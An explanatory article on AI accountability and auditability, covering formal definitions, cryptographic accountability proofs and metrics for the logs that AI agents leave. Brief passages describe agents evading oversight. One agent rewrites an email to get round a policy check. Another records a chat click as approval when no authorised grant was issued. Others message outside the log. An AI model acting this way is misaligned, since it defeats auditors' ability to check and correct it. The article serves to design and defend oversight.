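# Measuring AI accountability: benchmarks and standards for verifiable and auditable AI

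## What accountability, auditability and verifiability mean

AI accountability is the study and practice of making the people behind an AI system answer for what the system does. Measuring it means scoring how well someone outside the company can find out what happened, compare it with a rule and act on the result. In 2026, companies and governments committed to outside audits of AI without settling what those audits must measure. Executives of six companies signed a White House accord in September that provides for independent auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out that it sets no technical standard for what they must test. Under an Illinois law from July, auditors will check each company against the company's own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

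An example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these terms. A company runs an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then writes an email and sends it in a human operator's name. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information the company should have withheld. People will want to know what happened, whether the system followed the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can answer these questions with confidence for most agent systems now in use, because the records leave out intermediate steps, can rarely be checked mechanically against a policy, and seldom have any protection against undetected changes.

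### Accountability

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any person or body able to ask for this explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens traced the word to bookkeeping, and to the count of possessions that William I demanded of England's property holders in 1085. Today it is citizens who call the authorities to account.

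Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens disagreed, arguing that only the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being answerable from providing information voluntarily. The sanction does not have to be carried out. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone formally, and because forums often judge an actor's conduct favourably and may even reward it. A consequence can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose it directly. An audit office that exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister, so an auditor without any power to punish can still be part of an accountability relation.

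*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this scheme to AI and also concludes that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun argues that people affected by an AI system usually have little power over it, and that understanding what it did does not correct the imbalance. The prospect of a sanction can make a developer answer questions, accept a judgement and change the system. The actor here is normally a person or a firm. In *No One to Blame* (2026), which follows an earlier definition by Wieringa, developers and users justify a system's design, use and outcomes to forums such as regulators. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards as a separate element, since a forum needs a rule to judge by. In the email case, the company is the actor, a privacy regulator or a court might be the forum, and the standard would be a privacy law or the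 company's own policy.

Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly. They call a system accountable when an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations; they do not mention sanctions. This definition is practical because engineers can build systems to meet it and measure whether they do, whereas no software design can give a regulator its powers. A working definition that covers both uses is that accountability exists when someone can establish whether a system or person broke a rule, identify who is responsible, and demand an answer or impose a consequence.

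### Auditability, audit and verifiability

In an audit, an independent party gathers evidence about a claim and reaches a verdict on it. A system is auditable if an independent party can reach a defensible verdict about it from trustworthy evidence. An auditable system may go unaudited for years, and a careless auditor can audit it badly even if its records are in order.

Nian and colleagues require that the system produce, preserve and expose enough evidence, and each requirement rules out a different failure. The agent may never have recorded the text of the email, the company may have deleted the record after a week, or the company may have the record and refuse to show it. Nian and colleagues also divide auditability into five dimensions, from the recovery of actions to the integrity of the evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly,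 to include the organisation around the system, its documentation and its handling of data. It also separates auditability from explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its decisions. An auditor can establish that the agent sent confidential data against the rules even if nobody can explain why the model chose those words.

Companies also speak of "internal audits", which their own staff carry out. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard these as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results externally. Internal audits may be useful to the company, but they are not audits as defined here because they involve no independent party.

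A claim is verifiable if someone who does not trust the party making it can check it. Verifiability applies to a single claim, while auditability applies to a system. A sceptic might verify the claim "Our model of 3 March wrote this email", perhaps by a calculation, but "We handle customer data responsibly" needs an audit, with criteria and a good deal of judgement. A verifiable claim must also be definite enough to turn out false. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who worked on agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, objected that the White House accord is not definite enough. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls, so no later fact could show that they had broken their word.

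### Metrics, benchmarks and standards

A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number or a grade, such as the share of an agent's actions that appear in its record. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or methods. For example, a benchmark could consist of fifty staged incidents like the email, with each auditing method earning a point for every incident it reconstructs correctly from the record alone. A standard is a published set of requirements for judging a product, a process or an auditor. It may set a threshold on a metric, such as a duty to record 99 per cent of outgoing messages, or it may contain only requirements without numbers, such as a duty on auditors to declare their commercial ties.

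AI auditing is short of all of these. Verma and colleagues contrast it with auditing in finance, healthcare and software, where practitioners have established tools and metrics. The accord does not define who may assess a system or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her inference does not depend on that.

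### How the properties come apart

Suppose the company in the email case keeps a complete record of everything its agent does, protects the record against alteration and lets an independent auditor inspect it. The auditor finds that the agent broke the disclosure policy and that a manager had switched off the filter that would have stopped it. But no regulator has jurisdiction over the company, its customers have waived their right to sue, and the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, so the company will not even face bad publicity. The system is auditable, but its operator is not accountable. The case would meet the narrower definition of Nian and colleagues, since the auditor can name both the violation and the person responsible, but it does not meet the definitions of Bovens and Kun.

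Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. The relation that Bovens described is slightly less strict. A regulator who finds no usable record might fine the company for not having one, and Kun counts a refusal to supply information among the grounds for a sanction. The company would then have faced a consequence, though no one would know how the email came about.

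Proving where an answer came from does not make the answer any better. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug, and the company supplies a mathematical proof that its advertised model, unaltered, produced that exact answer. Anyone can check the proof, so the company's claim is verifiable as well as true, but it covers only which model ran and not whether the advice is safe.

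A developer can be transparent without making its claims verifiable. It might publish two hundred pages of test scores, descriptions of training data and incident counts while giving no outsider access to the model, the data or the incident files. Readers would then have to take every figure on trust. Bovens kept transparency out of his definition for the related reason that publication does not necessarily lead any particular forum to scrutinise what it reveals. Conversely, a company can use cryptography to prove certain claims about a model that it keeps secret.

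### Terms from cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. For a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditor who noted the hash of the agent's log on Monday can therefore tell on Friday whether anyone has edited Monday's entries.

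A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it, rather like a sealed envelope. To commit to the weights of a model (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), a company can take the weights *w*, add a long random number *r*, and publish the hash of the two together:

*c* = *H*(*w*, *r*)

The company can later reveal *w* and *r*, and anyone can then recompute *c*. Different weights would give a different hash, so the company cannot swap them. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the data and testing their guesses against *c*. If a company committed to its agent's weights before the email was sent, it cannot later give investigators a safer model and pass it off as the committed one. The commitment alone does not show whether the committed model wrote the email.

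A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer creates the signature with a private key that nobody else has, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that this signer signed exactly this file. A signed log entry therefore shows who vouched for it, but the entry may still be false.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the email case, the statement might be that the model behind commitment *c*, given a certain input, produces the text that the recipient received. The recipient's lawyer could check this without seeing the weights. Such a check has a soundness error, the largest probability that it accepts a false claim. If a false claim passes one round of checking half the time, it passes forty independent rounds with probability (1/2)⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

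An attestation is a signed statement by a hardware chip about which software it is running. The chip hashes the software as the machine loads it and signs the hash with a key protected inside the hardware. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's. The checker has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted the key. Every cryptographic guarantee holds only under assumptions like these, which make up its threat model, a statement of who may cheat and what they can and cannot do.

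### Terms for judging an audit

Auditors can have different levels of access to a system. With black-box access, they can only query it, for example by giving the agent test requests and reading the emails it writes. With white-box access, they can also inspect its weights and its internal states as it runs. Verma and colleagues also count system logs, technical documents and interviews with staff as evidence for an external audit, but neither term covers this material.

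The detection rate of an audit is the share of faults that it finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faultless cases that it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails disclose something confidential. An audit that flags 18 of the 20 has a detection rate of 90 per cent. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless emails, its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Even at these rates, only 18 of the 67 flagged emails, or 27 per cent, contain a disclosure, because harmless emails are so much more common. To work out either rate, someone must know which emails are faulty, and ordinary operation does not reveal this. Researchers can get round this problem by deliberately putting defects, called seeded faults, into a system.

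Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that people take it to measure. An agent might record the time and recipient of every email it sends but omit the text. It would score 100 per cent on the share of actions recorded, but an auditor could not tell whether any of those emails disclosed a customer's data. Audit reports can be misread in the same way. Desai cautioned that if major risks lie outside the agreed scope, customers may take a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

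## Accountability as a property that can be proved

In elections, auctions and contract signing, people often have to rely on an authority that could cheat them. Cryptographers design protocols for these situations, which specify what each participant should send and check, and many include a way to expose cheating. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, observed that no general definition existed for assessing how well a protocol does this, and proposed one. Researchers can use it to prove that a protocol exposes misconduct, much as they prove that a cipher is secure.

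Such a proof covers only whether the system identifies the right parties, which is less than accountability in Bovens's sense. *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) notes that punishment, whether a lost reputation or a court case, lies outside the proof. It adds that legal blame also requires intent and foreseeability, which its analysis ignores.

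### The judge's verdicts

The definition gives each protocol a judge, a procedure that identifies who misbehaved from the available evidence. A public judge uses only public data, so anyone can repeat the procedure. Other judges also use private evidence. For example, a voter can tell from her own records that her ballot is missing from the published list, and an outside auditor may receive evidence that the public cannot see. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, call such an auditor a mandated judge, a term that would also cover an AI auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

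Graf and colleagues write verdicts as logical formulas, with dis(*A*) meaning that *A* is dishonest. For example, the verdict

dis(*A*) ∧ (dis(*B*) ∨ dis(*C*))

blames *A* and at least one of *B* and *C*. The protocol's designer writes rules that say which verdicts the judge owes in which circumstances. In the email case, a rule might require the judge to state dis(company) or dis(manager) whenever a message discloses confidential data.

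Let *ℓ* be the length of the cryptographic keys and *δ* a number between 0 and 1. The judge provides accountability with error *δ* if two conditions hold however the dishonest parties behave:

Fairness: Pr[the judge states a false verdict] ≤ negl(*ℓ*)

Completeness: Pr[a rule applies and the judge states none of its verdicts] ≤ *δ* + negl(*ℓ*)

negl(*ℓ*), short for "negligible", is a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*ℓ* as the keys get longer. It allows for events such as someone guessing a key. Only completeness has the extra allowance *δ*, so a judge may miss some violations but must practically never blame an innocent party.

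The value of *δ* depends on the goal as well as on the judge. Suppose a benefits office issues 1,000 decisions, and a judge secretly tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to recompute it. A single false decision goes undetected with probability 1/2, so *δ* is 0.5 for the goal "no decision is false". Ten false decisions all go undetected with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so the same judge achieves a *δ* of about 0.001 for the goal "fewer than ten decisions are false". Both figures hold no matter which decisions are false, even if someone chose them to avoid detection. A detection rate measured on seeded faults has no such guarantee, because it covers only the faults that the testers thought of.

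Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, and found one of them unusable in practice. They proposed a repair that gave it a reasonable level of accountability. According to *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting*, researchers have since used the framework on several voting systems, including Helios and sElect.

### Noticing a violation and naming the culprit

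Verifiability requires less of the judge than accountability does, because the judge only accepts or rejects a run of the protocol. A goal is verifiable with error *δ* if the probability that the judge accepts a run that violates the goal is at most *δ* plus a negligible term. The judge must also accept when the parties behave honestly, since otherwise a judge that rejected every run would satisfy the definition.

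Küsters and colleagues proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. Under verifiability, a judge who rejects a run in effect states dis(*A*₁) ∨ dis(*A*₂) ∨ … ∨ dis(*A*ₙ), meaning that at least one party misbehaved, without identifying which. At the other extreme, individual accountability requires the judge to name particular parties, all of whom did misbehave. In *Automated Analysis of Accountability*, Bruni, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2017) draw the same contrast between detecting that a goal has failed and detecting who made it fail.

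In a small protocol called "whodunit", a judge can detect cheating without being able to tell who cheated. A sender is supposed to give the same value to a courier and a judge, and the courier then passes its copy to the judge. If the two copies differ, either the sender gave out two different values or the courier changed its copy, but the judge sees the same thing in both cases. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) shows that no judging procedure can be correct for this protocol. The paper repairs the protocol by making the sender sign the value and the courier forward the signature. The courier cannot forge a signature, so two different signed values prove that the sender cheated.

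### Misbehaviour as the cause of a violation

No judge could achieve completeness if it meant naming everyone who breaks the rules. A participant might deviate invisibly, for instance by whispering a secret to a friend, or in a way that harms nobody. Künnemann, Garg and Backes note that Jagadeesan and colleagues, who had worked on an earlier definition, acknowledged that the only auditor certain to name every dishonest party in their model was one who blamed everybody capable of dishonesty.

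Küsters and colleagues avoided this problem by having the designer write rules that state whom to blame for what. In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta and colleagues (2015) noted that the framework assumes these rules are complete and has no formal test for whether a verdict blames parties whose deviations were irrelevant. Künnemann, Garg and Backes objected that when several parties misbehave together, the rules are incomplete, unfair or a copy of the mechanism they are meant to judge.

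Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes replaced the hand-written rules with a general account of cause. Accountability in their scheme is always accountability for a particular security property *φ*, such as "no secret becomes public". A party misbehaves if its deviation causes a violation of *φ*. More exactly, a set of parties *S* causes a violation if:

- the violation occurred and the members of *S* deviated from the protocol;
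- the violation would still have occurred if everyone outside *S* had behaved honestly;
- no smaller group within *S* meets both of these conditions.

Suppose *A* and *B* each hold half of a key and together leak a secret. Neither could have done it alone, so the cause is {*A*, *B*}. If *A* and *C* leak another secret in a separate session, then {*A*, *C*} is a second cause. A fourth party who deviated in an unrelated way is in neither cause.

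In symbols, let *t* be a run of the protocol in which *φ* fails, and let *r*(*t*, *t*′) mean that *t*′ is an alternative run relevantly similar to *t*. The correct verdict is

apv(*t*) = {*S* : *S* is a smallest set for which there is a run *t*′ with *r*(*t*, *t*′), dishonest(*t*′) = *S* and *φ* false in *t*′}

where "apv" stands for "a posteriori verdict". If *φ* holds in *t*, the correct verdict is empty. A judging procedure provides accountability for *φ* if its verdict equals apv(*t*) in every possible run. The procedure sees only the evidence that the protocol leaves behind, while apv(*t*) depends on everything that happened. This version of the definition has no *δ*, because it treats cryptography as unbreakable and leaves out probability.

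### Checking accountability by software

Künnemann and colleagues proved that their definition is equivalent to a list of simpler statements, each about single runs of a protocol. Researchers can check these statements with Tamarin, a program that analyzes every run against an attacker who controls the network.

One of their examples is a hospital computer that lets doctors open any patient's file, because an emergency may require it, but demands a signature and logs each request. The property *φ* is that no exceptional request goes through. The judge blames the doctor if the log contains an exceptional request with the doctor's signature, and otherwise blames nobody. To prove this judge correct, Tamarin has to establish that:

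- every run falls under exactly one of the judge's two cases;
- a dishonest doctor can really get an exceptional request through;
- no exceptional request goes through while the doctor is honest;
- the judge never blames the doctor unless the doctor is dishonest;
- whenever the judge blames nobody, no exceptional request went through.

If any statement is false, the counterexample is an attack on the system's accountability. Such attacks are easy to overlook. Künnemann and colleagues also designed a version with requests that a chief of medicine must approve, and unintentionally introduced two errors. One error let an attacker pass off one type of signed message as another. The software found both attacks within five seconds.

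Few researchers carry out these proofs. In *Bridging Theory and Practice*, Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026) reviewed 53 papers from 2022 to 2025 that used Tamarin or a similar program, ProVerif. Among the properties checked, they counted authentication 38 times and accountability only 7 times. They suggest this may be because proving accountability requires modeling the evidence and the judge as well as the messages.

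### The test of Accountable Algorithms

In his doctoral thesis at Princeton (2015), Joshua Kroll proposed a protocol called Accountable Algorithms for automated decisions by public authorities. For example, a tax office might use a secret rule *y*, such as an income threshold, to choose which returns to scrutinise. Taxpayers want to know that the office applied the same rule to everyone and calculated correctly, but the office cannot publish the rule without helping people evade it.

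In Kroll's protocol, the office publishes a commitment to *y* before it begins. A taxpayer submits a return *x*, and the office computes the decision *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*). It sends *z* to the taxpayer with the random numbers needed to open its commitments to *x* and *z*. It also adds to a public log a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values satisfy *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*). Any taxpayer can then check that the decision follows from the return and the rule the office fixed at the start.

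Kroll analysed the protocol informally and considered only whether it would hold the office accountable. Künnemann and colleagues report a later analysis, which found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the office of cheating, so the protocol was not fair under the 2010 definition. The original protocol did not tie a return to the person who sent it. A taxpayer could, for example, claim to have declared a different income, and a judge could not tell who was lying. Künnemann and colleagues consider such a flaw fatal in practice because false accusations would destroy trust in the system.

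They proposed two repairs. In the first, both sides sign their messages, and the taxpayer makes and signs a separate commitment to *x*, which the office must put in the log. The office can then prove which return it received without revealing it to the public. The second stays closer to Kroll's design. The taxpayer chooses the commitment to *x* that goes into the office's own proof, which makes a separate commitment unnecessary but requires a modified zero-knowledge proof. Tamarin verified that both versions hold the office and the taxpayer accountable. Verification took 97 minutes for the first and 34 for the second.

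The repaired protocol still has weaknesses. An office can stall the process by posting an invalid proof, because an honest taxpayer will stop at that point and the judge considers claims only after the office declares that it has finished. The property *φ* covers wrong decisions but not decisions that never arrive. The judge also needs an oracle, an outside source that can confirm whether *z* is the right answer. An office might corrupt its log but still reach the correct decision, and the judge must then blame nobody because no violation has occurred. Künnemann and colleagues also had to remove the random choices that Kroll's protocol allowed, for example in lotteries, because their definition cannot handle them.

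### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is an accountability protocol in everyday use. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the bank's web address. Certificate authorities issue these statements, and a dishonest one could give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. Auditors check that the log operators have not tampered with the entries. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of logging.

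Künnemann and colleagues modelled a simplified version with one certificate authority, one log and two honest auditors. They proved that a judge can hold the authority accountable for entries that nobody properly registered, and the log operator accountable for showing different entries to different auditors. The proof took 41 seconds, or 50 seconds in an extended model that gave a dishonest operator more freedom in choosing what to show. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) later extended the method to protocols with any number of participants.

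Certificate Transparency works partly because its goals are so narrow. The question is whether a certificate authority had a proper registration for an address, not whether the website is honest. Even so, the judge in the model needs access to the authority's registration data. The results also depend on whom the researchers assume to be honest. They proved accountability for OCSP Stapling, a related protocol that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid, assuming that the service reporting the certificate's status is honest. Without this assumption, they found an attack in 12 seconds.

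### The email case

The company in the email case could build a similar system. Suppose all outgoing mail passes through a trusted gateway, which sends a message only if a filter or a manager has signed it, and logs the message with its signature. The filter signs a message after checking that it contains no account number from the customer database. A manager can sign to release a message that the filter has stopped. The property *φ* is that no message containing an account number leaves the company.

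When a customer complains, the judge looks up the message and searches it for account numbers. If the message contains one and has the manager's signature, the judge blames the manager. If it has the filter's signature instead, the judge blames the company, since a filter that followed its rule would have found the number. Fairness requires that nobody can forge a signature, and completeness requires that every message pass through the gateway. The proof would need no assumptions about the language model, because it would hold for any text the model produced.

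The oracle is less of a problem here than in Kroll's protocol, because anyone with the database can search a message for account numbers. A judge deciding whether a particular model produced the message would need a harder check, perhaps with access to the weights.

### Whether the premises hold for AI

The definition assumes that the parties have a protocol to follow, and that *φ* holds whenever they all follow it. If *φ* can fail even then, Morio and Künnemann conclude that either the protocol or *φ* is ill-defined. Language models do not satisfy this assumption. When the medical chatbot recommended a double dose, the company was running exactly the model it advertised, so nobody had deviated and the judge would have nobody to blame. The assumption does hold for the ordinary software around a model, such as the gateway, the permissions and the log, because engineers can specify what these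 must do.

To identify the parties, the judge must also be able, in practice, to link signatures to people and companies. This works well for a manager with a private key but less well for the agent in the email case, which sends messages in a human operator's name. If the agent signs with the operator's key, the judge will blame an operator who may never have seen the message. The verdict would be correct in the model, which treats anyone whose key the attacker controls as dishonest, but most people would call it unjust. Giving the agent its own key would solve part of the problem, but someone must still answer for the agent. Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* assigns this duty to the creators, operators and controllers of a system.

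*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) proposes a definition of accountability that includes systems that enforce it automatically while the parties remain anonymous. For example, an unidentified agent might forfeit a deposit when it breaks a rule. This could deter misconduct, but a customer would not learn from it whom to sue.

Cause is a difficult notion even without AI. Suppose a doctor can open a file alone or with the approval of the chief of medicine, and the two misuse the joint procedure. The doctor could have done the same thing alone, so under a naive comparison with alternative runs, only the doctor is to blame. Künnemann and colleagues get the intuitive answer, that both are to blame, by comparing only runs in which the trusted computer followed the same steps. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which alternatives should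 count.

When parties can communicate privately, *A* may hold back an attack until *B* sends a secret signal, and a judge who sees only the attack cannot distinguish this from *A* acting alone. Künnemann, Garg and Backes proved that, under realistic assumptions, no protocol can identify every misbehaving party in such cases. They recover a usable definition of accountability by ignoring dependencies that the misbehaving parties create among themselves. The judge will then name only parties who did deviate, but may miss some of their accomplices. AI agents that can exchange messages outside the log would raise the same problem. *Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* develops a procedure for assigning each agent a degree of accountability for a task that the team failed to complete. Benchmarks also test how well tools find the agent at fault from ordinary logs.

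For the things people most want from AI, the hardest requirement to meet is stating the goal in advance. Kroll, whose own protocol depended on an exactly specified function, argues that values such as fairness and privacy are abstract and contested, which makes them hard to specify as concretely as machines need. No one can write a *φ* that means "the email respected the customer's privacy" and expect everyone to accept it.

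Narrower goals are still possible, and some are useful. A company could commit to never sending an account number outside its network, to letting no agent make a payment without a signed permission, or to showing every auditor the same log. Each commitment is precise enough for a proof, and an outsider could hold the company to it. Certificate Transparency has goals this narrow, but it is useful because they cover a specific fraud that people fear. A narrow goal may still miss the harm it was meant to prevent. If an agent spelled out an account number in words, it would pass a filter that checks only for digits, and the judge would correctly report that nobody had violated *φ*.

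## Measuring the record an AI agent leaves

An auditor who investigates the email case did not see the agent send the message and has to work from what its software wrote down. Nian and colleagues proposed ten metrics for the quality of such a record, and a rule that uses seven of them to decide whether a system is auditable. They started from the verdict that an auditor should be able to defend, which has five parts:

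*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under investigation, such as sending the email. The context *c* covers what led up to it, including blocked attempts and approvals. The finding *ν* is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The chain *r* consists of the people and software components responsible, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different quality of the record, and Nian and colleagues call these action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

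### The five dimensions and their metrics

Action recoverability means that the record shows what the agent did. Only policy-relevant actions count, such as database queries, file changes, approvals and outgoing messages. Let *R* be the set of these actions, *N*(*s*) the fields that an auditor needs to reconstruct action *s*, and *K*(*s*) the fields about *s* that the record keeps. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any trace:

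ACR = |{*s* ∈ *R* : *K*(*s*) ≠ ∅}| / |*R*|

Record fidelity is the average share of needed fields that survive, taken over the actions that left a trace:

RF = average of |*N*(*s*) ∩ *K*(*s*)| / |*N*(*s*)|

A log that notes every database query but omits the arguments and results has perfect coverage and very low fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the context of an action. The agent might have drafted a different email first, run into a policy check, rewritten the text and then obtained a manager's approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments, each an unbroken series of steps in one phase, and define lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) and gap burden (GB):

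LPC = number of segments visible in the record / number of all segments

GB = total length of the segments missing from the record

Both are necessary, because a record that shows nine out of ten segments might be missing one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that LPC does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of every phase.

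Policy checkability means that a machine can determine from the record whether the agent complied. The framework covers only structural policies, such as "a manager must approve every email before the agent sends it". It leaves out policies that depend on meaning, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer". Checking a policy *π* against a record *L* gives "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which stands for "undecidable". For a set of policies Π, the structural policy decidability rate is

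SPDR = |{*π* ∈ Π : *π*(*L*) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

A companion metric, audit detection latency, is the time from a violation until an auditor can first establish from the record that it occurred.

Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back from the component that carried it out, through any tools and other agents, to the person who started it. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered part. Even when a chain is complete, experts may disagree over who caused a failure.

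Evidence integrity has a scale of four levels:

- Level 0 (none): someone can change entries without leaving a sign.
- Level 1 (append-only): nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): each entry carries a hash that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3 (signed): digital signatures allow an outsider to check the entries without relying on the original system.

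The tenth metric, verification cost, is the time it takes to check the whole record.

### Thresholds and a worked example

A run is auditable under the framework if it meets seven conditions:

ACR ≥ *τ*₁, RF ≥ *τ*₂, LPC ≥ *τ*₃, GB ≤ *τ*₄, SPDR ≥ *τ*₅, AC ≥ *τ*₆, IS ≥ *τ*₇

IS is the integrity level, and each deployment sets its own thresholds *τ*. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost have no threshold because they describe how quick or laborious an audit is, not whether it is possible. Nian and colleagues offer no method for choosing the thresholds and list this as a limitation. Without one, two companies can both call their agents auditable while keeping records of very different quality.

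Suppose the agent in the email case took 20 relevant actions that day, and the log contains 18 of them. Coverage is 18/20 = 0.90. Each action needs five fields, so the 18 entries should have 90 fields, but they have 81. Fidelity is 81/90 = 0.90. The log therefore has 81 of the 100 fields that a complete record would contain. One of the company's four policies requires a manager's approval before the agent sends customer data. The log has no field for approvals, so the auditor can decide compliance with three of the four policies, and SPDR is 3/4 = 0.75.

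If the company had set all three thresholds at 0.75 and met the other four conditions, its system would count as auditable. But the complaint about the email depends on whether a manager approved it, which no one can determine from the log. The averages also give every action and every policy equal weight, so they would be the same whether the two missing actions were harmless file reads or included the email itself.

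A cap on the total score can keep a high average from hiding a serious weakness. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a tool that grades agents from the recorded trace of a run, takes a weighted average of ten scores. But if the agent scores 29.9 or lower out of 100 for security, for faithfulness to its tools' results or for consistent execution, its total cannot exceed 30. A measure of auditability could likewise cap the total when a policy is undecidable and breaching it would do serious harm.

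### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

The approval field illustrates a general proposition in *Auditable Agents*. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy *π* requires. If any field in *F* is absent from every entry that could bear on *π*, then the policy is undecidable, written *π*(*L*) = ⊥. This follows because a policy is decidable only if the relevant entries, taken together, contain all of *F*. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but in practice it means that a company that omits one field from its log format makes every policy that needs the field undecidable, however many events it records.

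The proposition is too strict for policies that combine several requirements. A rule might require that an email have a manager's approval and go to an address inside the company. An email to an outside address breaks this rule whether or not a manager approved it, but the proposition classes the case as undecidable if the log has no approval field. A better definition would class a case as undecidable only if the missing field could change the verdict.

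Adding an approval field does not necessarily help, because the agent may fill it in itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a sequel to the framework by several of the same researchers, works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make the claim definite, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March. The firm's policy requires a grant for each of these emails. A separate authorisation server issues the grant after a signed-in person approves the recipient and the exact attachment. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log has no grant. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. An auditor who had only the agent's log might have accepted the click as approval.

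### The evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, each from a tool that members of the group built. None of the three pieces measures the five dimensions on a working system, and they acknowledge that the paper contains no complete audit.

For the first, they scanned the source code of six open-source agent projects with a program that detects security faults. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. Such faults matter to an auditor because an attacker who controls a tool might also corrupt the record of what it did. But they are only a proxy, since a project could keep good logs or none at all, however many security faults it has. The count is also uncertain, as only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When Nian and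 colleagues scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as probable false alarms. Most of these arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design.

The evidence on how much record-keeping slows an agent is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against policies, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay would hardly be noticeable. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a filter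 that missed 6 per cent of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. The experiment shows that a company can keep good records of the calls that pass through such a layer with little delay, but it does not measure how many actions bypass the layer.

The remaining experiment tests a way to work out which agent wrote what when the logs are missing. As several agents jointly write a text, the method slightly biases each one's choice of words, following a secret key. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, this fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, which is weak evidence for assigning blame, although other methods reached 4 per cent at most. The method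 also works only if someone installed it before the incident, and it cannot restore a missing approval or show that a surviving record is genuine.

### Why the log cannot measure its own coverage

The action coverage rate divides the number of logged actions by the number of all relevant actions. A log supplies only the first number. The worked example included the total, 20 actions, but in a real investigation an auditor who sees 18 entries cannot tell from them whether the agent took 18 actions, 20 or 200. Lifecycle coverage and attribution completeness have the same problem, but record fidelity does not, because it covers only logged actions.

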